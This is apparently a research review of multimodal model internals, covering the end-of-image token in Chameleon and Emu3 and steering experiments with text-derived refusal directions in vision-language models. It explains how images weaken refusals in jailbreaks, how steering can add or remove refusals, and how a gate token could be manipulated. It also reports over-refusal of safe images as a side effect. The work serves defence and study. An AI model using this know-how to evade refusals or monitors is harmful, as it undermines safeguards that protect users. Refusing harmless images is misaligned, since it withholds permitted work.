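### Separate regions in Chameleon and Emu3

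*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares native and non-native multimodal models. It calls a model native if it was trained from scratch on text and images, without a pretrained language model or a text-aligned encoder such as CLIP, and can generate both. The native models in the study are Chameleon and Emu3. Emu3's developers had released separate versions for generating and understanding images, so the researchers fine-tuned the generation version to do both. The non-native models are LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. All four were built on pretrained language models, though Janus and VILA-U can also generate images.

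The researchers ran 10,000 captioned photographs through the models and measured the cosine similarity between the residual-stream vectors of image and text tokens at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In both sizes of Chameleon, the median stayed below 0.10 at every layer. Emu3 started at about 0.2 and fell to 0 in the last layers. LLaVA also started at about 0.2 but rose to 0.5, and the other three non-native models also rose.

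A second measurement also takes the lengths of the vectors into account. A clustering algorithm grouped nearby vectors without being told which came from images, and the researchers scored the groups by whether each contained only one modality. The score is 1 when no group is mixed, and it was 1 at every layer in Chameleon and Emu3. In LLaVA, it fell from almost 1 to about 0.6 in the later layers.

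Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Transformers*, found a similar separation in a 7-billion-parameter model of Chameleon's design that also handles speech. They projected the model's internal states onto their directions of greatest variation. Text, images and speech fell into distinct regions at all four layers plotted, from layer 1 to layer 32, although the model receives all three as discrete tokens and its design treats them identically.

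Late-fusion models also start with image and text in separate regions. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared image and text tokens as they entered the backbone. The average cosine similarity was 0.02 between modalities and 0.21 within one, and a linear probe separated the two perfectly. LLaVA's later layers bring the modalities closer together, unlike Chameleon's, but not all late-fusion models follow this pattern. *Through the LENS* (2026) counts small neighbourhoods of internal states in which neither modality makes up 80 percent. In Qwen3-VL, these mixed neighbourhoods were common in the early layers, became rarer and then partly recovered, probably because the model feeds features from several depths of its encoder into the early layers of the backbone.

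In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024), image and text tokens activated similar weights inside frozen language models but occupied clearly different regions of the representation space. This is the most direct evidence that images and text can share weights without sharing representations.

### The end-of-image token as a gate

Chameleon can describe images, so information about the image must reach the text positions even if image and text states stay apart. To find the route, Serra and colleagues gave each model 10,000 animal photographs, each followed by an unfinished sentence about the animal, and measured how much the text positions attended to each image position.

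Every image ends with a special token that marks the switch back to text. In Chameleon-7B, this end-of-image token received 40 to 50 percent of the attention from text to image between layers 2 and 6, and at least 15 to 20 percent in the second half of the network. In Emu3, it received over 30 to 40 percent after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10 to 20 percent up to layer 13 and less than 10 percent after that, with the rest spread over the other image tokens.

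Chameleon's last ordinary image token received up to 86 percent of the attention in some layers, but a token can receive heavy attention without carrying useful information, so the researchers also tested what each token represents. For a photograph of a flamingo, for example, they took a token's vector, found the 30 most similar vectors from other photographs, and counted how many came from photographs of flamingos. The share exceeded 40 percent for Chameleon's end-of-image token and was near zero for its last ordinary image token. In LLaVA, the ordinary image tokens carried information about what the photograph showed, and the end-of-image token carried little.

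The researchers then blocked the route by zeroing the attention from text positions to the end-of-image token, and measured how well the model still answered questions about pictures (the VQAv2 test) and captioned them (the MS-COCO test). In a separate run, they blocked the ordinary image tokens and left the end-of-image token readable.

| Model | Questions: intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked | Captions: intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
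|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-34B | 0.59 | 0.39 | not reported | 0.47 | 0.01 | not reported |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

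The contrast is clearest in captioning. Blocking one token nearly eliminated captioning performance in both Chameleon models and halved it in Emu3, but hardly changed it in the four non-native models. Those four lost almost all of their captioning performance only when the ordinary image tokens were blocked.

The pattern is weaker for question answering than Serra and colleagues suggest. On VQAv2, Emu3 lost only 16 percent of its score when they blocked the end-of-image token, and 26 percent when they blocked the image tokens. Yet they write that Emu3's performance fell by about half across tasks and that the end-of-image token mattered more than all the image tokens. A caption needs only the gist of a picture, whereas a question may concern a detail. Emu3 seems to send much of the gist through the end-of-image token and to read many details directly from the image tokens.

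Pixtral and VILA-U still scored almost 0.4 with the image tokens blocked, presumably because many of the questions are easy to guess. Chameleon-7B scored only 0.25 with its end-of-image token blocked, so blocking it may have disrupted the model's answers in general as well as hiding the image. The same may be true of LLaVA and Janus, which scored zero.

Another experiment avoids this problem by replacing information instead of removing it. The researchers recorded the end-of-image state from a picture of one animal, such as a flamingo, and copied it into a run on a picture of another, such as a great grey owl. At the most effective layers, Chameleon then favoured the copied animal about 90 percent of the time and Emu3 about 75 percent, while LLaVA still named the animal in the picture. This is strong evidence that the end-of-image token controls what Chameleon and Emu3 identify in a picture,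 at least for a question as simple as naming an animal.

### Where the gate comes from

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's reliance on the gate at the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding that token from the text. Performance with the token blocked then recovered towards its normal level, because the models had learned to read other image tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left the gate in place. Two models with the same shared layers can therefore send image information along different routes, depending on their training.

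The researchers suggest that three factors together produce the gate: training to generate images as well as text, training from scratch, and a tokenizer that records local visual detail instead of meaning. Janus and VILA-U generate images but have no gate, so image generation alone is not enough. The study can't separate the effects of the other two factors because Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch with such a tokenizer. It also includes no model trained from scratch on continuous image patches, such as Gemma 4 12B, so it can't show whether early fusion in general produces a gate.

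A counter-example suggests that the kind of data matters. In *Mind the Gap No More* (2026), a model with a single shared vocabulary for DNA sequences and text showed no gap between the two. DNA already consists of discrete symbols, and the researchers left images and sound to future work.

### Earlier change in encoder-free models

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that image and text representations begin adapting to each other earlier in models they call native. They compared three native models (SOLO, EVE and SAIL) with three that join an encoder to a language model (two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and Cambrian).

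Their main measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Cosine similarity asks whether an image vector and a text vector point the same way. CKA asks whether the images are arranged relative to one another as the texts are. Take a few thousand image-text pairs and average the image states and the text states of each pair. Put the image averages in the rows of a matrix *X* and the text averages in the rows of *Y*, and subtract each column's mean. In its common linear form,

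CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 when the two arrangements match and 0 when they are unrelated. Rotating all the vectors of one modality, or stretching them equally, changes nothing.

A three-scene example shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose the states for pictures of a cold hearth, a candle and a bonfire are (10, 0, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, 2), and the states for their captions are (0, 10, 0), (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, 2). The first two numbers encode the modality and the third encodes how much fire there is. The cosine similarity between each picture and its caption is below 0.04, so by that measure the modalities are almost completely separate. Yet CKA is exactly 1, because it subtracts each modality's mean, which sets the first two numbers to zero and makes each picture's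 state identical to its caption's.

Zhu and Wu also used CKA to compare each modality with its own starting point, which shows when it changes. In the models with encoders, the text states changed first, while the image states stayed close to the encoder's output and changed later. In the native models, the image states changed much earlier. The text states also changed, but the timing differed between models. In SOLO, for example, they moved sharply at first and then partly returned.

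The researchers used two interventions to test whether these patterns affect the models' answers. In one, they added random noise to either layers 0 to 7 or layers 16 to 32 of six models and measured how far their scores fell on MMBench, a general test of questions about images. Early noise lowered the native models' scores by 21 to 24 percentage points, and late noise lowered them by 11 to 14. For the models with encoders, early noise lowered scores by 9 to 13 points and late noise by 18 to 20.

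In the other intervention, the researchers masked the few text tokens that image positions attended to most. Scores on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell by 43 to 50 points in the models with encoders and by 31 to 35 in EVE and SOLO. SAIL was left out because its attention works differently. This test is harder to interpret because masking probably disrupted more than the exchange between image and text. Every masked model scored between 36 and 54, while a model that always said "yes" would score about 67, since that is the answer to half of POPE's questions.

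The noise results are more convincing, but they don't show that mixing starts early. A model without an encoder has to use its first layers to identify what is in the picture, which an encoder would otherwise do. Its image states will change early, and early noise will harm it, even if those layers don't use the text. The first layers of Gemma 4 12B, which Harwath and colleagues likened to an encoder, come close to this. So image and text states may change in the same layers without influencing each other.

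### Why both studies can be right

The two studies have no native model in common, and they use the word "native" differently. EVE began as a finished chat model, so Serra and colleagues would not count it as native. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) uses the word for models trained on images from the outset and also for models without a separate encoder. Chameleon fits both descriptions. Zhu and Wu's result may therefore reflect the lack of a separate encoder, and the separate regions in Chameleon may reflect its training from scratch, its tokenizer or its image generation.

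The studies also measured attention in opposite directions. Serra and colleagues found that text positions in Chameleon and Emu3 rely heavily on one image token, while Zhu and Wu found that image positions in LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian concentrate on a few text tokens. Both could be true of the same model. Where the studies overlap, on versions of LLaVA, they agree that image states change little in the early layers and that the two modalities come together later.

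The fire example would resolve the remaining difference if real models keep images and text in separate regions but arrange them similarly. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) offers some evidence that Chameleon does this. The researchers measured the similarity between 1,000 images and their captions, then subtracted the average similarity of mismatched pairs. Matching pairs were closer than chance would predict in both Chameleon-7B and LLaVA-7B.

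They also tested whether Chameleon can use this common structure. They showed it images containing two colours, replaced the internal states of one colour's patches with a vector computed only from English colour words, and asked which colours it saw. At the best layer, Chameleon named both the substituted colour and the untouched one more than 80 percent of the time. However, the test used only 48 combinations of four basic colours, and finer comparisons gave weaker evidence. Individual patches matched the names of the objects they showed in LLaVA, but in Chameleon they did so at only one layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

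A more unified design doesn't reliably bring matching text and images closer together, either. *TorchUMM* (2026) tested models that answered each prompt with both text and an image, and measured how much closer the two answers were to each other than to answers from other prompts. OmniGen2, which has the least unified design of the models, scored 0.126, while the more unified Show-o2 and MMaDA scored 0.030 and 0.019.

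### Models that divide their own weights

Shared models also tend to split the work by modality when their design allows it. The clearest evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models. Shukor and colleagues, for example, found that experts in early-fusion models specialised by modality. They scored each expert from 0, if it received images and text equally, to 1, if it received only one modality. An expert with 95 percent image tokens scores 0.71. The middle layers scored lowest, which the researchers attribute to more abstract features that apply to both modalities. The learned router also outperformed a fixed rule that sent all image tokens to one expert and all text tokens to another, so some sharing seems to help.

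Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, saw experts specialise in a larger model with 256 experts per layer, also trained from scratch. Text experts dominated the early layers, and experts for images or for both modalities became more common in later layers. The model received its images through a frozen encoder, which may be why the pattern across layers differs. Even a simple division of weights helped. Each layer has a feed-forward part that processes positions one at a time, and giving text and image tokens separate weights there lowered perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13 (lower is better).

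Liang and colleagues went further and gave each modality its own copy of nearly all the weights, while letting every position attend to every modality. In the Chameleon setting, their model matched an ordinary shared model while using 55.8 percent as much training computation.

These patterns also occur outside early fusion. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) found experts that favour one modality in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which has a separate encoder. In Qwen3-VL, text accounted for at most 5 percent of the processing done by each of 462 experts.

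Such specialisation could limit the effect of refusal training on text, because the training would barely change experts that handle mostly images. But text experts would probably still process the step where a refusal starts, because the model generates the first word at the end of the prompt, which is normally a text position even when the harm is in a picture. The image experts matter more for recognising the harm.

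### What these results predict for refusal

If safety depends on image and text states lying close together, Chameleon should be worse than LLaVA at extending refusal from text to images, given the same refusal training. By contrast, if image and text states in encoder-free models adapt to each other from the early layers on, as Zhu and Wu describe, refusal learned from text should transfer to images more easily in EVE or SOLO than in LLaVA.

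The fire example suggests a third possibility. If the pictures varied in harm instead of fire, a direction learned from captions would still rank them correctly, even though the image and text regions hardly overlap. In a real model, the image region may also sit higher or lower along that direction, so a model using a threshold set on text would refuse too many pictures or too few. Steering experiments could test whether adding an image shifts a model's state in this way. If it does, developers would only need to correct the offset, without retraining the model to recognize harm.

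If most of the image information that reaches Chameleon's text positions passes through one token, the gate, then a probe on that token could show whether the model had recognised the harm in a picture it failed to refuse, and a monitor could use the same token. In LLaVA, the same information is spread over hundreds of positions. In Emu3, many details bypass the gate, so a probe there might miss a line of small print, and later fine-tuning could reroute the information. Serra and colleagues also warn that a small manipulation of the gate token could change how the model interprets the whole picture.

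Poor transfer and easy inspection could well occur together, since Chameleon has both the separate regions and the gate. The flamingo experiment could be adapted to test this by copying the end-of-image token's state from a run with a picture the model refuses to discuss into a run with a harmless one. If the model then refused, its refusal would depend on information at that token. If it described the harmful picture, the token would be carrying the content without triggering a refusal.

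## Steering experiments with the text refusal direction

Several groups have tested whether images push the internal state of a model too high or too low along the refusal direction learned from text. The models they tested attach an image encoder to a language model. They measured how far an image moves the internal state, moved the state back, and checked whether refusals returned.

Most of these experiments start from the image shift, which is the residual-stream vector at the last position of the prompt when a request includes its image, minus the vector when the same request is run without it. The shift contains everything the image changed at that position: the effect of what the picture shows, the effect of having a picture at all, and any effect on refusal. The competing accounts differ on which part of this shift makes the model stop refusing.

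### Leaving the text region, or looking safer

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* that the whole shift caused by an image weakens refusal. In their account, the image encoder and the language model were trained separately, so an image moves the model's internal state out of the region where the language model learned to refuse. They tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a similar model, ShareGPT4V, on 1,110 harmful written requests paired with harmless photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the requests without an image and 61.5 percent with the photographs. With a blank image, the figure was 56.9 percent, so the content of the photographs can explain little of the increase.

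Their method, CMRM (cross-modality representation manipulation), uses an image without content to estimate the shift. Let *h*ₜ be the state for the text alone, *h*꜀ the state for the text with a blank or noise-covered image, and *h*ₒ the state for the text with the real picture. The corrected state is

*h*\* = *h*ₒ + α(*h*ₜ − *h*꜀)

where α sets the strength. (A later equation in the paper subtracts the same difference, which would push the state further from the text region. The plots show states moving towards that region, so the plus sign is presumably the intended one.) Applied to every layer, the correction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53 to 3.15 percent when the researchers calculated it separately for each request, and to 5.41 percent when they used one vector for the whole dataset. At α = 2 the states overshot the text region and the answers deteriorated.

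These effects are large, but all the harm in these requests is in the text. CMRM reverses the change that a blank image makes to the model's state. If the real image is also blank, *h*ₒ equals *h*꜀, and at full strength the formula returns the text-only state. The experiment therefore shows that an image can suppress a refusal the text would have triggered, but not whether the model would refuse because of something harmful in an image.

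Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, hold only part of the shift responsible. They compare each picture with a caption of it, so that the content stays roughly the same and the main change is from text to image. They also compute a safety direction *s* from written requests, by subtracting the average state for unsafe ones from the average for safe ones. This direction points away from refusal, the reverse of the refusal direction *d* used so far. Their method, ShiftDC, splits the image shift *m* in two:

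*m* = *x*(image) − *x*(caption)

safety-relevant part = (*m* · *s* / ‖*s*‖²) *s*

The rest of *m* is the safety-irrelevant part, which carries the visual information. ShiftDC subtracts only the safety-relevant part from the image state.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, the first for visual detail and the second for how close it is to refusal. A request with a caption describing a street assault is at (1, 10), and the same request with the photograph is at (7, 8), so the image shift is (6, −2). With *s* = (0, −1), the safety-relevant part of the shift is (0, −2) and the irrelevant part is (6, 0). Removing the safety-relevant part gives (7, 10), which keeps the visual detail and returns the refusal coordinate to its value with the caption.

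The evidence for this account comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4. A linear probe trained on written requests classified new ones as safe or unsafe with about 90 percent accuracy at middle layers, but it classified about 70 percent of the image versions of unsafe requests as safe. The image shift's cosine with *s* was above 0.7 for requests that got past refusal and below 0.2 for those the model refused. Even blank images produced a positive cosine.

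As in the example, a state corrected by ShiftDC always has exactly the caption's coordinate along *s*, so its measure of harm comes from the caption and everything else comes from the image. This may be a sensible defence, but its success does not show that the original image state contained information about the harm. When Zou and colleagues trained a new probe on the image versions, it reached only about 65 percent. An offset alone would not have hurt a probe trained on images, so the model seems to have also represented the harm in these inputs poorly.

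The study's own benchmark results also show that images do not make every harmful request look safer. On MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to refuse 49 percent of the requests as plain text, 45 percent with a generated picture and 69 percent when the picture contained the harmful words. The generated pictures made the model slightly less compliant than text did, and the same was true of three of the five models tested. ShiftDC lowered the two rates with pictures to 38 and 40 percent.

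### Recognised harm and late refusal signals

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object that ShiftDC's requests do not state the harm in their text, so a model may simply have misread the image. They instead paired openly harmful text with images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the states at the last position formed three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. The direction of greatest variation separated harmful from harmless requests, and the second separated refusals from answers. Many of the harmful answers also contained safety warnings. They conclude that the model recognised the harm but that the image kept it from refusing.

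They measured this using the direction from the average refused state to the average answered state, calculated from harmful requests only. The image shift had a larger component along this direction when the model went on to answer than when it refused. For harmless requests, the component was close to zero, as expected if the direction tracks lost refusals rather than the presence of an image.

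Both accounts may be right about their own data. When the harm is written in the prompt, the hidden state at the end of the prompt can easily encode it, but the model still fails to refuse. The model can fail to detect harm that appears only in the image. The three groups may also look more clearly separated than they should, because the harmless examples came from ordinary benchmarks such as ScienceQA and differ from the harmful requests in subject and style.

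A refusal can also fail because its signal arrives late. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal layer by layer. They built a vector with a 1 for each word typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. At each layer, they converted the state at the last position into scores over the vocabulary, as the model normally does only after its final layer, and computed the cosine similarity between these scores and the vector.

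The signal was strong for openly harmful requests, with or without a matching picture. It was weaker for jailbreaks (requests phrased to get past refusal) and peaked nearer the end of the network. It peaked later still for jailbreaks that included a generated image, and answers tended to be more harmful when the peak was later. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model is still combining image and text in layers where a text-only request would already have triggered a refusal.

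The image cannot be the only cause of the delay, because openly harmful requests kept their strong signal when paired with an image. The delay appeared when an image was combined with indirect wording. The method detects refusal only in a form that already resembles refusal words, so it would miss an earlier signal that merely marks the request as harmful.

Even a late signal can be useful for detection. The researchers scored each input by adding up the cosines over the most responsive layers. On MM-SafetyBench, a random harmful input scored higher than a random harmless one 99.7 percent of the time in LLaVA and 91 percent of the time in Qwen-VL.

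### An audit with random controls

In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested five models at three layers each. For each of the fifteen combinations of model and layer, they averaged the image shift over prompts with harmless images. They then gave the model jailbreak images and subtracted the average direction, scaled to the length of the shift that a harmless image caused for the same prompt. Subtracting a large vector from a model's state might change its answers whatever the vector represents, so as a control they also subtracted random vectors of the same length.

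LLaVA-1.5-7B refused all 63 test prompts without an image, because the researchers had kept only prompts that it refused as text. With an image, it refused 15.9 percent of them. The subtraction at layer 16 raised that rate to 61.9 percent, while the random vector left it unchanged. Because of how the researchers selected the prompts, the experiment cannot detect prompts that the model refuses only when an image is added.

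The table gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points, at layers roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Random vector, all three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +6 | +46 | +69 | −2 to 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +6 | +28 | +54 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +12 | +23 | +62 | −3 to +3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | +6 | +52 | +79 | −2 to 0 |
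| Pixtral-12B | +29 | +69 | +70 | −8 to +2 |

The image shift beat the random vector by a statistically clear margin in 13 of the 15 combinations. The two exceptions were at early layers, where the effect was small. Since the direction came from harmless images and restored refusals of jailbreak images, part of the loss of refusals must come from simply having an image in the prompt. The average shifts for harmless and jailbreak images were also similar, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99.

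Yin and colleagues also suggest that both kinds of image push the state the same way, and differ only in that jailbreak images push it further. Their probe results give this little support. Position along the shared direction distinguished the two kinds of image only modestly, with an average score of 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes that used the whole state scored 0.99 both before and after the researchers removed the shared direction, so most of the usable difference must lie elsewhere in the state. A direction that works well for steering can therefore be poor for detecting harm. The reverse also happens, as *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which difference-of-means directions did well at detection and badly at steering.

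How much safety the subtraction restores depends on what counts as a refusal. The figures above come from checking the start of each answer against a list of refusal phrases. When Llama-3.1-8B judged the answers instead, the average gain fell from 41 points to 8. Before any correction, the judge counted 81 to 95 percent of the answers as refusals, while the phrase list found 11 to 32 percent. The two measures gave the same label only 43 percent of the time. Under the judge, the image shift still produced a larger gain than the random vector in 13 combinations, so the effect is specific to the direction. But the fall from 100 to 15.9 percent probably overstates how much safety the image removed, because many answers that didn't open with a listed phrase were deflections or softer refusals.

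Liu and colleagues got a worse result with the same Llama model as the judge. They asked it whether each answer was safe, and it rated 61.5 percent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers unsafe. However, they used different prompts and asked the judge a different question.

The size of the effect also varied within the audit. A second run on LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 16 raised refusal from 15.9 to only 34.9 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute this smaller increase to including the prompts used to calculate the direction in the test set, but that overlap would normally inflate a method's results. In a third test, with 40 prompts, refusal rose from 10 to 32.5 percent at the standard strength and to 72.5 percent at double strength. These results show no plateau around the standard strength, although the paper describes one.

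The second run also tested a direction derived from written requests alone. Subtracting it raised refusal by 17 points on average, compared with 22 for the image shift and −1 for the random vector. This is the audit's most direct evidence that a direction learned from text affects how a model responds to images. An emphatic written instruction to ignore the image raised refusal more than either the text direction or the image shift, by 27 points on average, although the gain on LLaVA-1.5 was less than 10.

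### Why the LLaVA and Pixtral directions do not transfer

LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have residual streams with 5,120 dimensions, so a direction from one can be subtracted in the other. Yin and colleagues tried this in both models and restored almost no refusals. The two models' directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between 0.007 and 0.038. The researchers conclude that the direction is strongly specific to the architecture and that each model family needs its own.

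The practical advice is sound, but the failure is weak evidence that the two models work differently. There is no reason to expect separately trained networks to store the same information along the same coordinates. Shuffling LLaVA's 5,120 dimensions and adjusting all its weights to match would not change its behaviour, but its old refusal direction would no longer work. A fairer comparison would learn a mapping between the two models' states from harmless inputs, then test whether the mapped direction restores refusals.

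### Re-centring with pictures of nothing

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* tests the text direction more fully. The researchers calculated it from written instructions in the usual way, asked models to caption safe and unsafe images, and amplified whatever component of the state lay along the direction:

*h* + α(*h* · *d*)*d*

At most layers, this steering made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried some information about harm in images. But the models also began to refuse safe images. When steered at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4 percent of them. This happened because safe and unsafe images both had large positive coordinates along the refusal direction, so the formula pushed both towards refusal.

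The researchers' remedy, MARS (modality-agnostic refusal steering), starts by measuring the state a model produces for an image without content. They ran 128 images of random plain colours through each model, averaged the states, and subtracted this average from the state of every real picture.

In the earlier example, the photograph of an assault had a refusal coordinate of 8. Suppose a photograph of a loaf of bread has a coordinate of 5 and the coloured squares average 6. With α = 1, the raw formula doubles each coordinate, so the bread photograph moves to 10 and the assault photograph to 16, both towards refusal. Re-centring subtracts the squares' average from the original coordinates, which puts the bread at −1 and the assault at +2. A one-sided gate then sets negative values to zero, so only the assault photograph is steered. The step length is the distance from the re-centred state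 to the nearer of two text averages, one for accepted instructions and one for refused instructions. If that distance is 3, the assault photograph moves from 8 to 11 on the original scale.

Re-centring lowers every picture's coordinate by the same amount, so the bread and the assault are still 3 apart and it adds no information about harm. The zero point now separates pictures that lie further towards refusal than an empty image from those that do not. We would expect to need this correction if the image region is arranged similarly to the text region but offset from it.

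The table shows refusal rates for unsafe videos paired with innocent-sounding questions and for captioning requests on ViSU, a collection of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images.

| Model | Unsafe images, before → MARS | Safe images, before → MARS | Safe images, MARS without re-centring | Unsafe videos, before → MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% → 43% | 0% → 1% | 4% | not reported |
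| Molmo2 8B | 0% → 68% | 0% → 7% | 99% | 29% → 69% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11% → 70% | 1% → 10% | 64% | 5% → 12% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14% → 79% | 0% → 2% | 15% | 29% → 88% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23% → 51% | 0% → 1% | 5% | 26% → 78% |

The video results are more striking because neither the direction nor the neutral average came from videos. The exception is InternVL3.5, which still rarely refused unsafe videos. The method also worked on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only a third of the harmful written instructions. A direction calculated from those 33 refusals raised its refusal rate for unsafe images by 28 points.

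Re-centring did the most to protect safe images, and eight coloured images worked about as well as 128. Removing the gate hardly changed the refusal rates, because pictures with a negative coordinate then move towards acceptance. However, it lowered scores on MMMU-Pro, an exam with questions about images, by up to two points. Gating matters more when a method adds a refusal vector to every input. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to make vision-language models refuse questions outside chosen subjects. The model refused 97 percent of permitted questions when training included no safeguards for them, and 0.5 percent with a learned gate and related training terms. Its refusal rate on forbidden subjects stayed at 95 percent.

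Several limitations weaken the MARS figures somewhat. The researchers counted refusals by stock phrases. The image test asked only for captions, and describing a disturbing photograph isn't necessarily harmful, so a higher refusal rate there isn't always an improvement. The paper calls the side effects on Qwen3.5 modest, but the model's accuracy on MMMU, a related exam, fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent. The ablations also don't test a random direction in place of the text direction. The results partly make up for this, because a random direction would not be expected to single out unsafe images.

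Steering can also remove refusals. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied models that refused ordinary questions about pictures after receiving a cautious safety instruction. Suppressing refusal-related states restored answers based on the picture, so the models had still been using visual information while refusing.

### Do images push towards compliance or refusal?

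ShiftDC finds that images make harmful requests look safer to the model, while MARS finds that even harmless images fall on the refusal side of the scale. The audit by Yin and colleagues seems to support MARS. They report that a "refusal direction" derived from text has a positive cosine similarity with the image shift in all fifteen combinations, with an average of 0.35.

The sign of that direction is easy to misread because the paper does not state which average it subtracts from which. The steering results show that the direction points from refusal towards compliance. According to the paper's tables, subtracting it raised refusal in 13 combinations, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in none. Subtracting a vector that points towards refusal should lower refusal, as ablation does in text models. Yin and colleagues also describe both vectors as running from refusal to compliance. The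 positive cosine therefore means that the images pushed these models towards compliance, which agrees with ShiftDC.

The audit's ranking of the methods is a poor guide to how the originals would compare, because two of its labels are misleading. It calls the text direction "CMRM-like", but CMRM subtracts the effect of an empty image, which makes it more like the audit's average image shift. The audit's "ShiftDC-like" vector is the average shift for jailbreak images minus the average for harmless ones, whereas the original ShiftDC direction comes from text.

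| Work | What it measures | Direction it compares with | What a positive value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftDC | State with image minus state with caption | Safe text minus unsafe text | The image moved the state towards "safe" |
| Audit | State with image minus state without | Answered text minus refused text, judging by its effect | The image moved the state towards answering |
| MARS | State with image, with nothing subtracted | Refused text minus accepted text | The state lies on the refusal side of zero |

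MARS measures where a state lies on the refusal direction, while the other two measure how far an image moved it. Both findings can hold for the same picture. In the example, the photograph of the assault is at 8, well on the refusal side of zero, but its caption is at 10, so the picture moved the request 2 units towards compliance. A state above zero also doesn't necessarily lead to refusal, since even accepted requests averaged 2.8 in the worked example at the start. To contradict ShiftDC, MARS would have to show that pictures lie further towards refusal than matching text does, and it doesn't make that comparison.

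Differences in depth are a less likely explanation. Zou and colleagues plot layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MARS steers at layers 22 to 26, depending on the model, but the audit found the same sign at early, middle and late layers. The directions also differ somewhat, since ShiftDC sorts its text by harm and MARS sorts it by the model's response. An image could weaken the harm signal while strengthening the tendency to refuse. But models refuse most of the harmful text in such datasets, so both directions probably mix harm and refusal.

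The models seem to differ, though. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to every request and changed nothing else. Qwen3-VL-8B refused about 30 percentage points more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. By contrast, Pixtral-12B's rate of harmful answers rose from 48 to 81 percent. LLaVA-1.5-7B became less safe by 39 points, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B showed no clear change.

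Longer input did not cause the extra refusals in Qwen3-VL. Padding the text to the same number of tokens as the largest image left the model's refusal rate unchanged at 54 percent, while the image raised it to 86 percent. In Li and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B had also refused more often when given a blank square.

These results are consistent with the choice of models in the steering studies. The audit includes LLaVA and Pixtral, which a blank image makes more compliant, and LLaVA is also one of the two models ShiftDC analyses. MARS includes Qwen3-VL, which a blank image makes more cautious. The audit could not have detected extra caution because it kept only prompts that the models already refused. So the three measurements do not conflict, but the models may still react to images in opposite ways. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had no access to internal states, so they could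 not confirm that the image shift in Qwen3-VL points towards refusal. Measuring that shift on matched prompts, including ones the model answers as text, would show whether it does.

Their experiments also raise a doubt about the plain images used for re-centring. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one. Averaging over many colours should deal with the effect of colour. But if the coloured squares differ in size from the real pictures, the neutral average may be off by an amount that depends on the model.

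### No strict early-fusion model among them

Every model steered in these experiments has a separate image encoder. The natively multimodal Qwen3.5 comes closest to an exception. Steering it with a text direction more than doubled how often it refused unsafe images, so early training on images did not stop the text direction from working. But Qwen3.5 also lost far more accuracy than the adapted models, and a result from one model is not enough to tell whether its training caused the larger loss.

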